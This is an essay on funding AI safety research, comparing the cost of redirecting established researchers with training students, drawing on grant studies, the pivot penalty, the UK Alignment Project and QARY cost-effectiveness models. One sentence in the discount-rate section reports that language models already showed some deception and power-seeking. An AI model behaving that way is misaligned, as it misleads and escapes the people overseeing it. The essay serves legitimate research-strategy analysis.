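Comparing the two effects shows how much money scientists would need to accept a less similar topic. If a certain amount of extra money raises the chance of applying as much as a certain amount of extra similarity does, that money would make up for a topic being that much less similar. A large sum also attracts competitors, so a scientist may stay out of a generous competition because they expect everyone else to enter. Myers therefore predicted how many rivals each scientist would expect, using how close everyone else was to the topic, and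 held that number constant.

In the 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, getting scientists to change subject by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives only the phrase "a substantial amount of funding", but the online appendix repeats the fourfold figure. If quadrupling a grant adds $1 million a year, the ordinary grant is about $330,000 a year. That is plausible, since the appendix puts the average first-year award at around $400,000 including overheads.

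A standard deviation is a fairly small change. The appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested Zika vaccines in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually similar next project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in similarity. The difference between those two projects is worth roughly $1 million a year to the scientist, even though the animals and much of the method stay the same.

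### Why the price may be lower in AI safety

Machine learning researchers would probably need less money to change subject than medical researchers do, partly because their equipment is easier to reuse. A single medical instrument often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for the new topic, while computing power serves a safety experiment as well as any other. Machine learning researchers' specialised knowledge and tastes are harder to transfer. If a professor of computer vision wanted as much as a medical researcher to switch to studying deception in language models, redirection would be unaffordable on any normal budget.

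The price of redirecting a scientist also depends on their alternatives. Everyone in Myers's data could apply to the NIH's open competition and continue their existing work, so a targeted grant had to be more attractive than that. A professor whose usual funder has just turned them down would presumably move for much less. A safety funder that approaches scientists soon after a grant ends might therefore pay little more than the cost of the research itself.

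NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted grants to fill gaps in the research they fund. Scientists may avoid some of those topics because they seem dull or unpromising, not because they are far from the scientists' own work. That would make changing subject look more expensive than it is. Political pressure may have the opposite effect, because members of Congress ask for research on diseases with effective lobbies, and scientists may already find those topics attractive.

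None of these reasons weakens the finding about similarity, which is the more useful one for a safety funder. A funder who wants more applicants could raise the grant or describe the problem so that more researchers recognise it as close to their own work. A call that asks people who study adversarial examples for better tests of a model's safeguards may attract more applicants than a call for "alignment research" that offers much more money, and rewriting a call costs almost nothing.

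### What the money buys

Targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists. Myers also estimated how much scientists publish because of a grant, and concluded that the higher productivity of those who pursue targeted research may more than offset its extra cost. This conclusion is more favourable than that of the 2018 working paper, which found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal.

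Dinerstein reports from the working paper that targeted grants increased the number of publications by 16–24% without getting them into better journals, and that many scientists returned to their main interests once the money ran out. The studies of Swiss and Norwegian grants also found that changes in direction often didn't last. How bad this is depends on what the funder wants. Four years of a productive professor's work may be worth funding even if the professor then leaves, especially if the problem is urgent. A funder who wants a permanent safety laboratory should expect to pay for longer than one grant.

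Both findings are about scientists who chose to apply, so they can't show how productive reluctant scientists would have been if a large enough grant had persuaded them.

### The pivot penalty

Someone who does move may find that the new work has less influence than the old. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured this for 25.8 million papers. For each author of a paper, they compared the journals that the paper cites with the journals the same person had cited before. They defined the size of the pivot as

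pivot = 1 − (r · p) ÷ (|r| |p|)

where p lists how often the researcher's past papers cited each journal, and r lists how often the new paper cites each one. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A paper that draws on the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that shares no journals with its author's earlier work scores 1.

They then looked at how many papers became hits, meaning the 5% most cited in their field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were more than three times as likely to be hits as those with the largest (7.4% versus 2.2%).

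But those percentages come from different people. Researchers who stay close to their old subject may be better, or may have been lucky enough to start in a popular one. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the large pivots still did worse, but the gap was much smaller. The difference between 7.4% and 2.2% therefore exaggerates the effect of moving. A funder needs the same-researcher comparison because it is deciding whether a particular professor should move.

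Even the comparison within one career could mislead, because people may change subject when they have run out of ideas, and their next papers would have done badly anyway. Hill and colleagues tested this with retractions. After a retraction, scientists who were building on the withdrawn paper have to find something else to study, for a reason that has little to do with their ability. Those scientists made larger pivots than comparable researchers, and the impact of their work fell.

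The shift to COVID-19 research is a closer parallel to AI safety. In 2020, scientists from many fields turned to an urgent new problem with little existing literature. Papers on COVID-19 attracted a great deal of attention, which helped almost everyone who wrote one, but papers by researchers who had moved further from their previous work still did worse than papers by those who had already worked close to the subject. This penalty appeared across fields, levels of productivity, types of collaboration and sources of funding, so a grant or a co-author probably won't remove it.

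### Age and specialisation

The penalty grows by about 1.6% for each year of a researcher's career. Someone who moves twenty years later in their career than an otherwise similar colleague would face a penalty about a third larger. This disadvantage is much too small to justify ignoring senior professors, who may be far more productive to begin with.

Two other studies suggest that age matters even less. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a researcher's specialisation is associated with about 25.7% more citations per paper, but that this reward shrinks over a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than others in the first twelve years of their careers and more after that.

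These results don't directly contradict the 1.6%. A senior scientist with several students can work on many topics, and switch between them often, without moving far from familiar literature. The pattern fits professors who add a safety project to an existing laboratory better than those who abandon one subject for another. It may also reflect survivorship bias, since scientists who switched often and published little may have left research within twelve years.

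### Objections to the measure

Kao and Reinstein (2025) published *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, a review of an earlier version of the pivot study, for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the findings but had four concerns. One was that the study measured distance using journals rather than fields. Journals are more precise in some subjects than in others, and a researcher may start citing a different journal without changing subject.

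The evaluator also suggested other explanations for the penalty. Rewards may come later, for instance because readers take longer to notice an outsider's paper, in which case an early citation count would underrate it. Journals' preferences may also have changed. If editors have come to favour specialists, outsiders' papers could appear in less prominent journals even when they are just as good. The COVID-19 results don't settle either point, because the scientists who had moved furthest were also the least known to their new readers.

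A remaining concern is that the study pays too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) note in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* that physicists who turned to biology helped launch molecular biology. A contribution that large might justify many forgettable papers by outsiders. The study looked at hits rather than average papers, and large pivots produced fewer of them. But it counts one paper in twenty as a hit, and the founding of a new science is far too rare to noticeably change the percentages.

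### Does the penalty apply to machine learning researchers?

The measure may treat a move into AI safety as very small. Suppose that half of a professor's past references are to NeurIPS papers, 30% to ICML papers and 20% to papers from a computer vision conference. The professor then writes about deception in language models, again with half the references to NeurIPS and 30% to ICML, but with 20% to a conference on language processing. If conferences count in the same way as journals, the pivot is

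1 − (0.5² + 0.3²) ÷ (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.11

This is near the bottom of the scale, where papers do best. A number theorist who had never cited any of those conferences would score 1 for the same paper.

One interpretation is that the professor has made only a small move. The readers, reviewers, experimental methods and much of the background knowledge are mostly the same. If the penalty comes from changing these, a machine learning researcher will face little of it in empirical safety work, while a mathematician or an economist will struggle more. That would favour machine learning professors over the physicists whom John Wentworth wants to recruit, at least for work that other researchers will read and cite.

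The measure may instead miss what makes safety research difficult. Choosing a problem that bears on catastrophic risk takes judgement that the professor may not have, and two papers can cite the same conferences while only one addresses such a problem. Much alignment theory is published on internet forums, which a count of cited journals mostly leaves out. For empirical work the small-move interpretation seems more convincing, but nobody has calculated the penalty for machine learning researchers who began publishing on safety, though the papers needed to do so are public.

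Citations are also a poor measure of what a safety funder is paying for. A professor whose hit rate falls by half after moving from image recognition to safety has lost influence, but the image recognition papers were worth little or nothing to the funder. The fall matters when the funder compares this professor with someone else who could do the same safety project. Even the full gap between 7.4% and 2.2% could be worth accepting if the professor was originally four times as likely as the other candidate to produce important work.

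Newcomers to a field lack a reputation and contacts there, so people may overlook their good work, and a drop in citations does not always mean a drop in quality. Safety organisations could reduce this part of the penalty by inviting redirected professors to workshops and reading their drafts. They would find it harder to replace the knowledge that a professor spent twenty years building up in another subject.

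### Newcomers pay too

If students who change discipline also face a pivot penalty, it would be unfair to count the penalty only against established researchers. Xiang and colleagues examined 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

The study measured the distance between two subjects by how much the language in the abstracts of their published papers differs. A move from computer hardware to theoretical computer science scored 0.07, physics to astronomy 0.32, and psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average applicant who changed subject moved 0.305, a little less than the distance from physics to astronomy.

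After adjusting for grades, test scores and several other differences, that average move was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission. The university admitted 15% of applicants overall, so this is a small drop of 0.8 percentage points, about the same as for an undergraduate average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. The drop may be about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a referee in the new subject, but that result was statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures of distance.

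Among students who got in, those who had made an average-sized change of subject were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given point than comparable students who had stayed in their subject. Some took longer, and some may have dropped out. Those who changed subject published about as much as those who stayed and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to be among the most cited students in their year, so there was no sign that exceptional successes made up for the delay.

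Selection could bias these results in either direction. If committees admitted only the most promising people from other disciplines, those students were better than typical applicants, and a programme that admitted more freely might see a larger penalty. On the other hand, people who like variety may be more likely both to change subject and to lose interest in finishing, in which case the move itself didn't cause the penalty.

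Established researchers who change subject lose citations, while these students mainly lose time. A delay is a serious disadvantage if only a few more years of research will matter. But the average move in this study is bigger than the one most newcomers to technical safety make. A computer science graduate who joins a machine learning group to work on safety has hardly changed discipline, though the mathematicians and physicists that some programmes seek may well need longer. Training, like redirection, sets people back least when they come from a closely related field.

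### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is running the largest public attempt to pay researchers to take up alignment. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a £15 million fund. In the original call for applications, *The Alignment Project* (2025), the institute welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject and hoped to attract researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

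The process was quick by academic standards. Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, and those on the shortlist spent four weeks improving their proposals with help from a research sponsor. Decisions were due by November. The help matters as much as the speed, because a professor new to alignment may have a useful method but not know which problem to apply it to.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced the results of its grant programme in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the programme's page.

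Even the largest grant, which was for a whole project, was worth little more than the extra sum that an NIH scientist wanted every year for a modest change of topic. Either researchers will move into alignment for much less money than medical scientists want for switching viruses, which would be good news for redirection, or most of the eight hundred applications came from people already close to the subject. Myers's finding about similarity suggests that many applicants were close. Some may also have described their existing work as alignment.

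It isn't clear how much the institute has spent. The February announcement gives £27 million as the total funding available, made up of the original £15 million and £12 million from new and existing partners. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also describes the £27 million as now available. But the programme page lists over £27 million as the sum awarded in the first round.

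Both can be true if the institute spent the whole fund on the first round. That would fit the change in plans: the announcement said applications for another round would open in the summer, but the programme page now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. The page may instead give the size of the fund as if all of it had gone out in grants. If the 60 projects shared £27 million, they received an average of £450,000 each.

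### How many grantees are new to alignment

The announcement doesn't include the number of grantees who had never worked on alignment before, which is important for choosing between redirecting researchers and training new ones. The 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other subjects. That range suggests many grantees were newcomers, but some researchers in these fields may have already worked on alignment for years.

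The three projects that the UK AI Security Institute describes in detail show how much the cost of changing subject could vary. One is Scientist AI from Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, whose purpose was already safety research before it got the grant. Another, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, applies the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI systems. They plan to study, among other things, how a system's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget. This looks like real redirection, because they are applying a familiar method to a new problem.

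Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have the hardest project to classify, because its success could help safety, capabilities or both. With most training methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, Bruno De Luca, had developed a method whose results follow a known probability distribution. The grant funds work to test the method on a larger scale and see whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions. The project will also test whether a related change to the model makes training faster and improves performance.

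The institute could find out what its grants achieved by following the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down, who received the same four weeks of advice as the 60 winners. If most of the 41 are publishing on alignment in 2028, the advice or their own interest was enough and the grants made little difference, as may have happened with the Swedish grants. If they have gone back to their old subjects while the winners are still working on alignment, the grants probably did redirect researchers. Counting the earlier alignment papers of all 101 would show how many were new to the subject.

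### Pay

Myers measured how much research funding it takes to get scientists to change subject, but scientists can't simply take that money home. Personal pay is a separate obstacle, and its size depends on the kind of move. A professor who accepts an Alignment Project grant keeps a university salary and can return to the old subject afterwards, so pay is barely an obstacle. Someone who leaves an AI company for a nonprofit or a grant-funded career may have to take a large pay cut.

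According to Holton and Yagudin's figures from 2024, a technical researcher who left a private organisation to live on philanthropic grants would lose at least $120,000 a year, and more if the employer also paid in shares. For somebody with a mortgage and children, that loss could matter more than any argument about AI risk.

Funders can make up the difference, but not for many people. At around $1.33 to the pound, £450,000 is about $600,000. That would cover a base salary of $250,000 for less than two and a half years, with nothing left for computing or assistants. At a university that already pays the professor, most of the same sum can fund students and experiments.

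Researchers who join safety teams at AI companies largely avoid the problem because they can keep an industry salary. This may be part of why so many of the best-known moves ended at OpenAI or Anthropic. It also suggests leaving full-time hiring to companies, which can afford it. A philanthropist will usually get more from funding professors who stay in their posts and give part of their laboratory to safety.

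A company can hire away a professor who stays on an ordinary university salary at any time by offering far more, and may want them for capabilities work. If a funder has spent three years helping that professor learn AI safety, the field could lose them just as they become most useful. Grants that also pay for several students reduce the risk, because the students may continue the work after the professor leaves.

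## A cost-effectiveness model that compares the two

A funder choosing between the two routes has to compare a professor's next few years with the possible career of an undergraduate. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models that express the cost-effectiveness of both routes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per $1 million. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition and two conference events for people already in machine learning. A companion model covers four programmes for students.

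Most of the inputs are guesses. The modellers admit that many are second-hand and were chosen after only "a short moment of thought", and they want the results to inform decisions rather than determine them. The models are still useful because they show which guesses affect the results.

### How the scale works

One QARY is a year (2,000 hours) of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness, done now and at peak productivity. Any other year of research counts for more or less than that. The model adds up each participant's research over 60 years:

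QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

Here t is the number of years since the programme began. The constant s is how many scientists this type of researcher is worth, and the constant a is their ability compared with the average machine learning researcher. The other terms can change from year to year: h is the amount of research the person does that year, r is its relevance compared with adversarial robustness, p is their productivity compared with its peak, d is the discount for research done later, and k is the chance that they are still in AI.

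The modellers calculate this total with and without the programme. They multiply the difference by the number of participants and divide the result by the cost in millions of dollars.

The simplest example for professionals is a $100,000 programme for 100 average scientists, none of whom would otherwise do any work relevant to safety. The programme gives each of them a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. It would produce 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per person, or 60 for the group, which is 600 per $1 million.

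In the student example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. That makes 58 × 0.02 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million. Each student produces nearly twice as many QARYs as each professional, but costs $20,000 instead of $1,000.

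Neither example discounts later research. At the models' usual discount rate of 20% a year, 60 years of work are worth about 4.5 years of work done now. Discounting lowers the professional programme to 45 QARYs per $1 million and the student programme to 2.9. The professional programme's advantage grows from about ten times to sixteen, entirely because the students start two years later.

### Whose work counts for more

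The models give a research scientist a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or a doctoral student 0.1. After graduation, a doctoral student's weight rises to about 0.67, an average based on the chances of becoming a professor, a scientist or an engineer.

A modeller defended the gap between scientists and doctoral students by pointing to how few students become scientists, and thought the gap would be even larger if measured by citations. The weight of ten for a professor is harder to assess. It presumably reflects the students a professor directs, in which case a funder shouldn't count those students again. The models also have no pivot penalty, so a professor who moves from computer vision to deception in language models is worth just as much on the first day as before.

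The Center uses its own judgement to rate the relevance of each topic. It rates research on trojans (another name for backdoors) as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. It gives a rating of 100 to work on power aversion, meaning AI systems that avoid seeking power. According to the modellers, two plausible sets of ratings could lead to results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

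### The results

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event on safety at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop on safety at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
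| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a very able doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

At face value, the conference events are far more cost-effective than any student programme. The social scores about 85 times as high as the stipends, the best student programme, and the workshop scores about ten times as high as the stipends. But the prize competition scores barely higher than the stipends, so a programme doesn't score highly just because it recruits professionals.

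Cost explains much of the ranking. The social event cost about $15 a head, the workshop $200 and the competition $300. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with a scholarship, cost around $80,000 a head. Atlas also had aims besides technical safety research, but the models don't include these, and the modellers hadn't discussed their inputs with its main organisers.

The competition scored low because many of its entrants were engineers, and because the modellers thought half of the other entrants' research was already about trojans. They estimated that the competition shifted only 2% of those entrants' later research. A hypothetical prize for work on power aversion, with $15,000 less to spend, scores 9,900 compared with the competition's 390, mainly because the Center considers that topic much more relevant. A funder who considered the two topics equally relevant would have little reason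 to prefer the hypothetical prize.

### Where the social's score comes from

According to a reader who ran the code, the model expects about 310 people at the social. Their weights add up to about 680 scientists, because many of them are professors. The modellers assumed that the event raises the relevance of the average attendee's later research by about 0.05 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. Over 60 undiscounted years, the benefit is

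680 × 0.0515 × 60 ≈ 2,100 QARYs

Discounting, changes in productivity and departures from AI reduce the 60 years to about 4.3, and the total to 150.

A rise of 0.05 is larger than it sounds. It is equivalent to about one attendee in 200, or between one and two people per event, switching from irrelevant work to trojans for the rest of their career. Anyone who stayed for more than five minutes counted as an attendee. Even Gates's interviews, which were far longer, led few people to do anything new at work.

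The modellers estimated the shift in participants' research without measuring it directly. They asked people who knew the programmes which topics participants worked on before and after, multiplied the answers by the Center's relevance ratings, and adjusted the results for consistency. They call this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and would rather compare participants' publications before and after the event with those of similar people who didn't attend. The workshop took place in 2022, so four years of later papers are now available for this.

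The reader who ran the code was surprised that a social event could make attendees' research 25% more relevant, from about 0.21 to 0.26. They traced the increase to one line, which they interpreted as 103 people each gaining 0.2 QARYs. But the modellers explained elsewhere that they multiplied the chance of working on each topic by the topic's relevance, so the line may mean that the event has a one-in-five chance of moving one person out of 400 to work 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. In that case, nearly the whole score would depend on whether that one person changes topic.

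The social could still be a good use of $5,200. It would do no better than the stipends only if the shift were 85 times smaller than estimated, or one convert to trojans research among roughly 16,500 attendees. The workshop's shift would have to be only about ten times smaller, which is a thin margin for an estimate based on people's impressions.

A shift close to zero is also possible, because people who attend safety events often work in the field already. *ML Safety Social*, by Tamirisa and Bharathi, advertised a similar event at ICLR in 2025 to researchers "currently working on or interested in safety-related topics". Earlier events had drawn 150 to 300 people. Attendance near the bottom of that range would roughly halve the model's estimate, and the estimate could fall much further if the attendees were already safety researchers.

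A funder also cannot buy 29,000 QARYs with $1 million, because that would take about 190 socials and machine learning has only a few major conferences a year. Larger events have diminishing returns too. Almost all of the workshop's budget went to awards, and a version with $75,000 less for awards would still produce 250 of the 360 QARYs. The last $75,000 therefore bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. That is more than four times as cost-effective as the stipends, if the assumed shift is right.

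### Paying people to change their work full time

Light nudges, which cost and change very little, get the high scores. The modeled option closest to redirection is paying a scientist to work on safety full time, which scores 170, about the same as the student group.

The scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and moves for a year from irrelevant work to research on trojans, which has a relevance of ten. That would produce 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, but small reductions for time and productivity lower the total to 84. At $500,000 for the year, this is about 170 QARYs per $1 million.

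The scientist's score depends heavily on the tenfold ability. A scientist of average ability would score 17, slightly less than the summer course. A funder who redirects people therefore has to choose them well, whereas in the models, everyone at the conference events has only average ability.

On the other hand, the models disadvantage the funded scientist by counting their benefit only until the grant ends, while counting the social's small effect for the rest of each attendee's career. At a 20% discount rate, the first year accounts for about a fifth of the value of a long career. A scientist who stayed in AI safety after the grant, with someone else paying their salary, would score roughly 850.

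The model's assumptions are even less favorable to the doctoral student. The 8.7 QARYs cover only the five years of the doctorate, when the student counts as a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive as at their peak. But people fund doctorates largely for what graduates do next. If the student stayed on the same topic at the usual weight of 0.67, the score would rise from 35 to about 400. The scientist would then be about twice as cost-effective as the student, instead of five times.

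### A professor and a fellow on the same scale

The models include neither a long grant to a professor nor a fellowship like MATS, but the same formula can give a rough comparison.

Take a grant of $600,000, which may be about the Alignment Project's average. Suppose that it persuades a professor of average ability to spend half of their research time on something as relevant as trojans for three years. After discounting, three years are worth about 2.2, so the grant produces

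10 × 10 × 0.5 × 2.2 = 110 QARYs

or about 180 per $1 million. If half of the professors who get such grants would have done the same work anyway, the result is 90.

Now take a twelve-week MATS place at the maximum of $62,000, which leaves out housing and staff. Suppose that one fellow in five becomes a safety researcher who would otherwise have done something else, starts a year later as an ordinary scientist, and stays on a topic as relevant as trojans. That career is worth about 3.6 discounted years, so each place produces

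0.2 × 1 × 10 × 3.6 = 7.2 QARYs

or about 115 per $1 million.

The inputs are too rough to separate the grant's score of 90 from the fellowship's 115. If the professor were worth three scientists instead of ten, the grant's score would fall to 27, and if the fellow became an engineer, the fellowship's would fall to 12. Including the pivot penalty would lower the grant's score further, and including the missing costs would lower the fellowship's. The grant would keep much of its value even if the professor later returned to their old subject, because at a 20% discount rate the first three years account for about half the value of a career.

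AI Safety Camp provides a check against a real programme. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin, put the cost of each new researcher at up to $30,000. In an online discussion of the result, one participant credited each new researcher with ten QARYs, or 333 per $1 million. Another pointed out that at a 20% discount rate even an endless career is worth only about five. The first participant then applied the discount, counted only the half of new researchers assumed to become scientists, and got 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before they start would halve that figure.

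These figures are for research with a relevance of one. If the camp's converts work on something as relevant as trojans, the final estimate of about 38 becomes 380, which is better than the stipends. So the judgement about relevance can move the camp from one of the worse programmes on the list to one of the better ones. The professor's and the fellow's results also depend on this judgement, but it cancels out in a comparison between them if both would work on the same topic.

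### The research discount rate

The modellers discount research by 20% a year, so a year of research that starts next year is worth 0.8 of one that starts now. A third-year undergraduate would take about eight years to finish a doctorate. One year of research now is worth about six years of research starting then (1 ÷ 0.8⁸).

Someone who expects later research to be more useful would use a negative discount rate. If research becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of research now is worth only 0.23 of a year of research done eight years from now. The table shows how much later research equals one year of research now.

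| Change in value for each year of delay | Starting in 1 year | Starting in 3 years | Starting in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 17 years |
| 20% less | 1.25 years | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |
| No change | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 20% more | 0.83 years | 0.58 years | 0.23 years |

The choice of discount rate can reverse the ranking of the programmes, and at very low rates the stipends score highest. High rates lower Atlas's score most, because its participants are the youngest, and favour the student group, some of whose members are already doctoral students. The workshop scores 2.6 times as much as the stipends before any adjustment for time, productivity or people leaving AI, and almost ten times as much after all three.

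But the discount rate matters much less to a funder choosing between a professor and a fellow. The students in the models were mostly undergraduates or still at school, while many MATS fellows already have a master's degree or a doctorate. If a fellow starts useful research a year after a professor would, a 20% discount rate makes the fellow's work only 20% less valuable. The comparison of the NeurIPS events with student programmes is therefore a poor guide to the value of fellowships.

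The modellers argue for 20% mainly because new topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first. One more person makes far more difference to a topic with three researchers than to one with 300, and early researchers can also influence what later ones study. The modellers think that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, it might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. They consider even 30% plausible and say that shorter timelines would also raise the rate.

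The field's growth is consistent with a high discount rate. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew by 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, or about 54% a year. If one person's influence is inversely proportional to the size of the field, each year of delay would have reduced that influence by about 35%. A discount rate of 20% corresponds to growth of 25% a year.

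However, this reasoning applies best to people who start a new topic. Someone who joins interpretability in 2027 instead of 2026 doesn't delay the start of the subject. If the field stops growing, then by this argument the penalty for joining it late stops growing too. A funder might reasonably use a high rate for a professor who would start work on a neglected problem and a much lower one for someone joining a large team.

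The opposing view is that the most valuable safety research needs AI models and concepts that don't exist yet. The modellers replied in 2023 that language models already showed some deception and power-seeking, so researchers could study these problems on a small scale. They also expected tests of AI behaviour to remain useful even if AI systems came to work completely differently.

There is now a stronger argument for waiting, because AI is getting better at doing research. *You should delay engineering heavy research* argues that researchers should postpone some projects because AI will soon make them much easier. Its author asked whether each paper they had contributed to in 2024 was worth doing then, and concluded that one showing how to steal part of a commercial language model was. So waiting loses more value on some projects than on others, and a single discount rate for all research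 hides this.

Some people go further and expect most of the important work to happen just before AI becomes extremely powerful, with AI doing much of it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who say this may just lack ideas, but says there is some logic to it, because if AI will soon do most alignment research, people could concentrate on getting trustworthy work out of it.

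*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for starting long-horizon research now, because AI agents could later take over what people have begun. One commenter replied that short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful, since deep theory takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that people can't always put off work intended for a distant future without losing something.

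These arguments affect the two routes differently. AI might be able to build large experiments cheaply in a few years, which is a reason to delay funding a professor to build one now, but less of a reason to delay funding a professor who works out which experiments are worth running. The same goes for newcomers, but they need time to learn to judge problems well, so a funder who wants that judgement in three years has to start training them now.

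A discount rate also reduces the value of later research gradually, whereas a date after which human research no longer helps would reduce it to zero.

### Readers' doubts

Several readers asked where the numbers came from. One said the results for the conference events seemed to depend on how many people the events converted, yet the write-up didn't explain those estimates. A modeller said they had consulted people who knew the programmes, and agreed that surveys before and after each event would be better. They also argued that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on conversions. The assumed effect on relevance differs between the professional programmes by a factor of about two, while cost per head differs by a factor of about 20 and the average participant's weight by a factor of about seven.

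The reader objected that the ranking would clearly change if one event actually converted 100 times as many people as another. The reader also wrote that a model that turns its makers' intuitions into decisions may help the makers, but others learn little from it beyond what those intuitions are. This criticism seems right about the scores. It is less damaging to the model's structure, since the modellers published the code so that anyone could put in their own numbers.

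Others were puzzled that one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 research years. A modeller confirmed that tenfold ability and tenfold relevance explain the figure. But one reader checked the code and found that every ability setting they could see was 1, not 10. Without the tenfold ability, the figure would be 17, so the setting is worth checking before reusing the comparison.

Another reader asked which inputs were the Center's own opinions and which came from feedback or other evidence. The reader also asked whether the Center had changed its spending because of the results. A change would at least have shown how much the Center trusted the results.

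### Later evidence

No later model seems to score both professionals and students. Holton and Yagudin assessed only one training programme, and Arkose measured months of acceleration instead of research.

Coefficient Giving has relied more on surveys and individual histories. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the Coefficient team that funds recruitment and training, reports that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. It argues that a person who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field adds a whole career to it in a fraction of the time. In the model's terms, a few days of recruiting can produce many years of research, if the friend wouldn't have joined anyway.

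In 2023, the team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, 60% included a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and conferences on effective altruism at 12%. MATS, then still new, got 2%.

That is better evidence for student groups than the model's score of 140, which was not supported by any survey of careers. But Coefficient found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and people may have been more likely to mention programmes Coefficient funded because Coefficient was asking. The answers also mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022.

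The author also thought in 2021 that recruitment and training did several times as much good as grants for technical safety research, perhaps ten times as much, though the gap has since narrowed. In the Center's model, by contrast, the student group comes out slightly behind the funded scientist. The estimates may differ because a grantmaker who looks back at the people now doing important work will see the few students who became exceptional, while the model assumes that the average member of a student group has roughly average ability.

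The survey is much less useful for deciding whether to approach professors. It asked respondents, including promising people early in their careers and staff at AI companies and safety organisations, what had brought them to where they were. Few funders were trying to redirect established researchers before 2023, so outreach to professors was unlikely to appear among the answers. The survey also can't show how many students joined a university group and then went into something else, which a funder would need to work out the cost of each new researcher.

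## How the choice depends on when advanced AI arrives

Many people who expect advanced AI soon reason from a deadline after which research by humans will hardly matter, instead of discounting later research gradually. Their case for redirecting established researchers has three premises:

1. Human safety research is valuable mainly before a certain date. After that, either AI does the research or people have lost the chance to affect what happens.
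2. Newcomers take longer than established researchers to produce their first useful safety research.
3. The nearer the date, the bigger the share of the remaining time that a long lag uses up.

They conclude that a funder who expects the date to be near should favour people who are already skilled.

People who accept that there is a deadline can disagree about when it falls. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, advice from early 2025, puts it at when AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. From then on AI would do the alignment research, assuming people still controlled it, so recruitment is "on a deadline". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the date when AI takes over AI research from the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Human researchers might still be useful between the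 two, for instance by checking the AI's work. But their results have to reach AI companies in time to affect how the companies build their models, so the last useful research may come well before either date.

### How much useful time each route leaves

By the rough formula for comparing programmes, a dollar spent on a route is worth

p × q × (T − L) ÷ c

or zero if the lag, L, is greater than T, the number of years until human safety research stops mattering. As before, p is the chance of success, q the value of a year's research and c the cost per person.

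The table shows the useful time, T − L, in years, assuming a lag of six months for a redirected researcher, a year for a fellow and five years for a doctoral student.

| Route | T = 2 | T = 6 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected researcher (L = 0.5) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Fellow (L = 1) | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Doctoral student (L = 5) | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A doctorate that starts now has no value if the deadline is two years away. To match redirection, its p × q ÷ c would have to be 5.5 times as high with six years left, and 1.9 times as high with ten years left.

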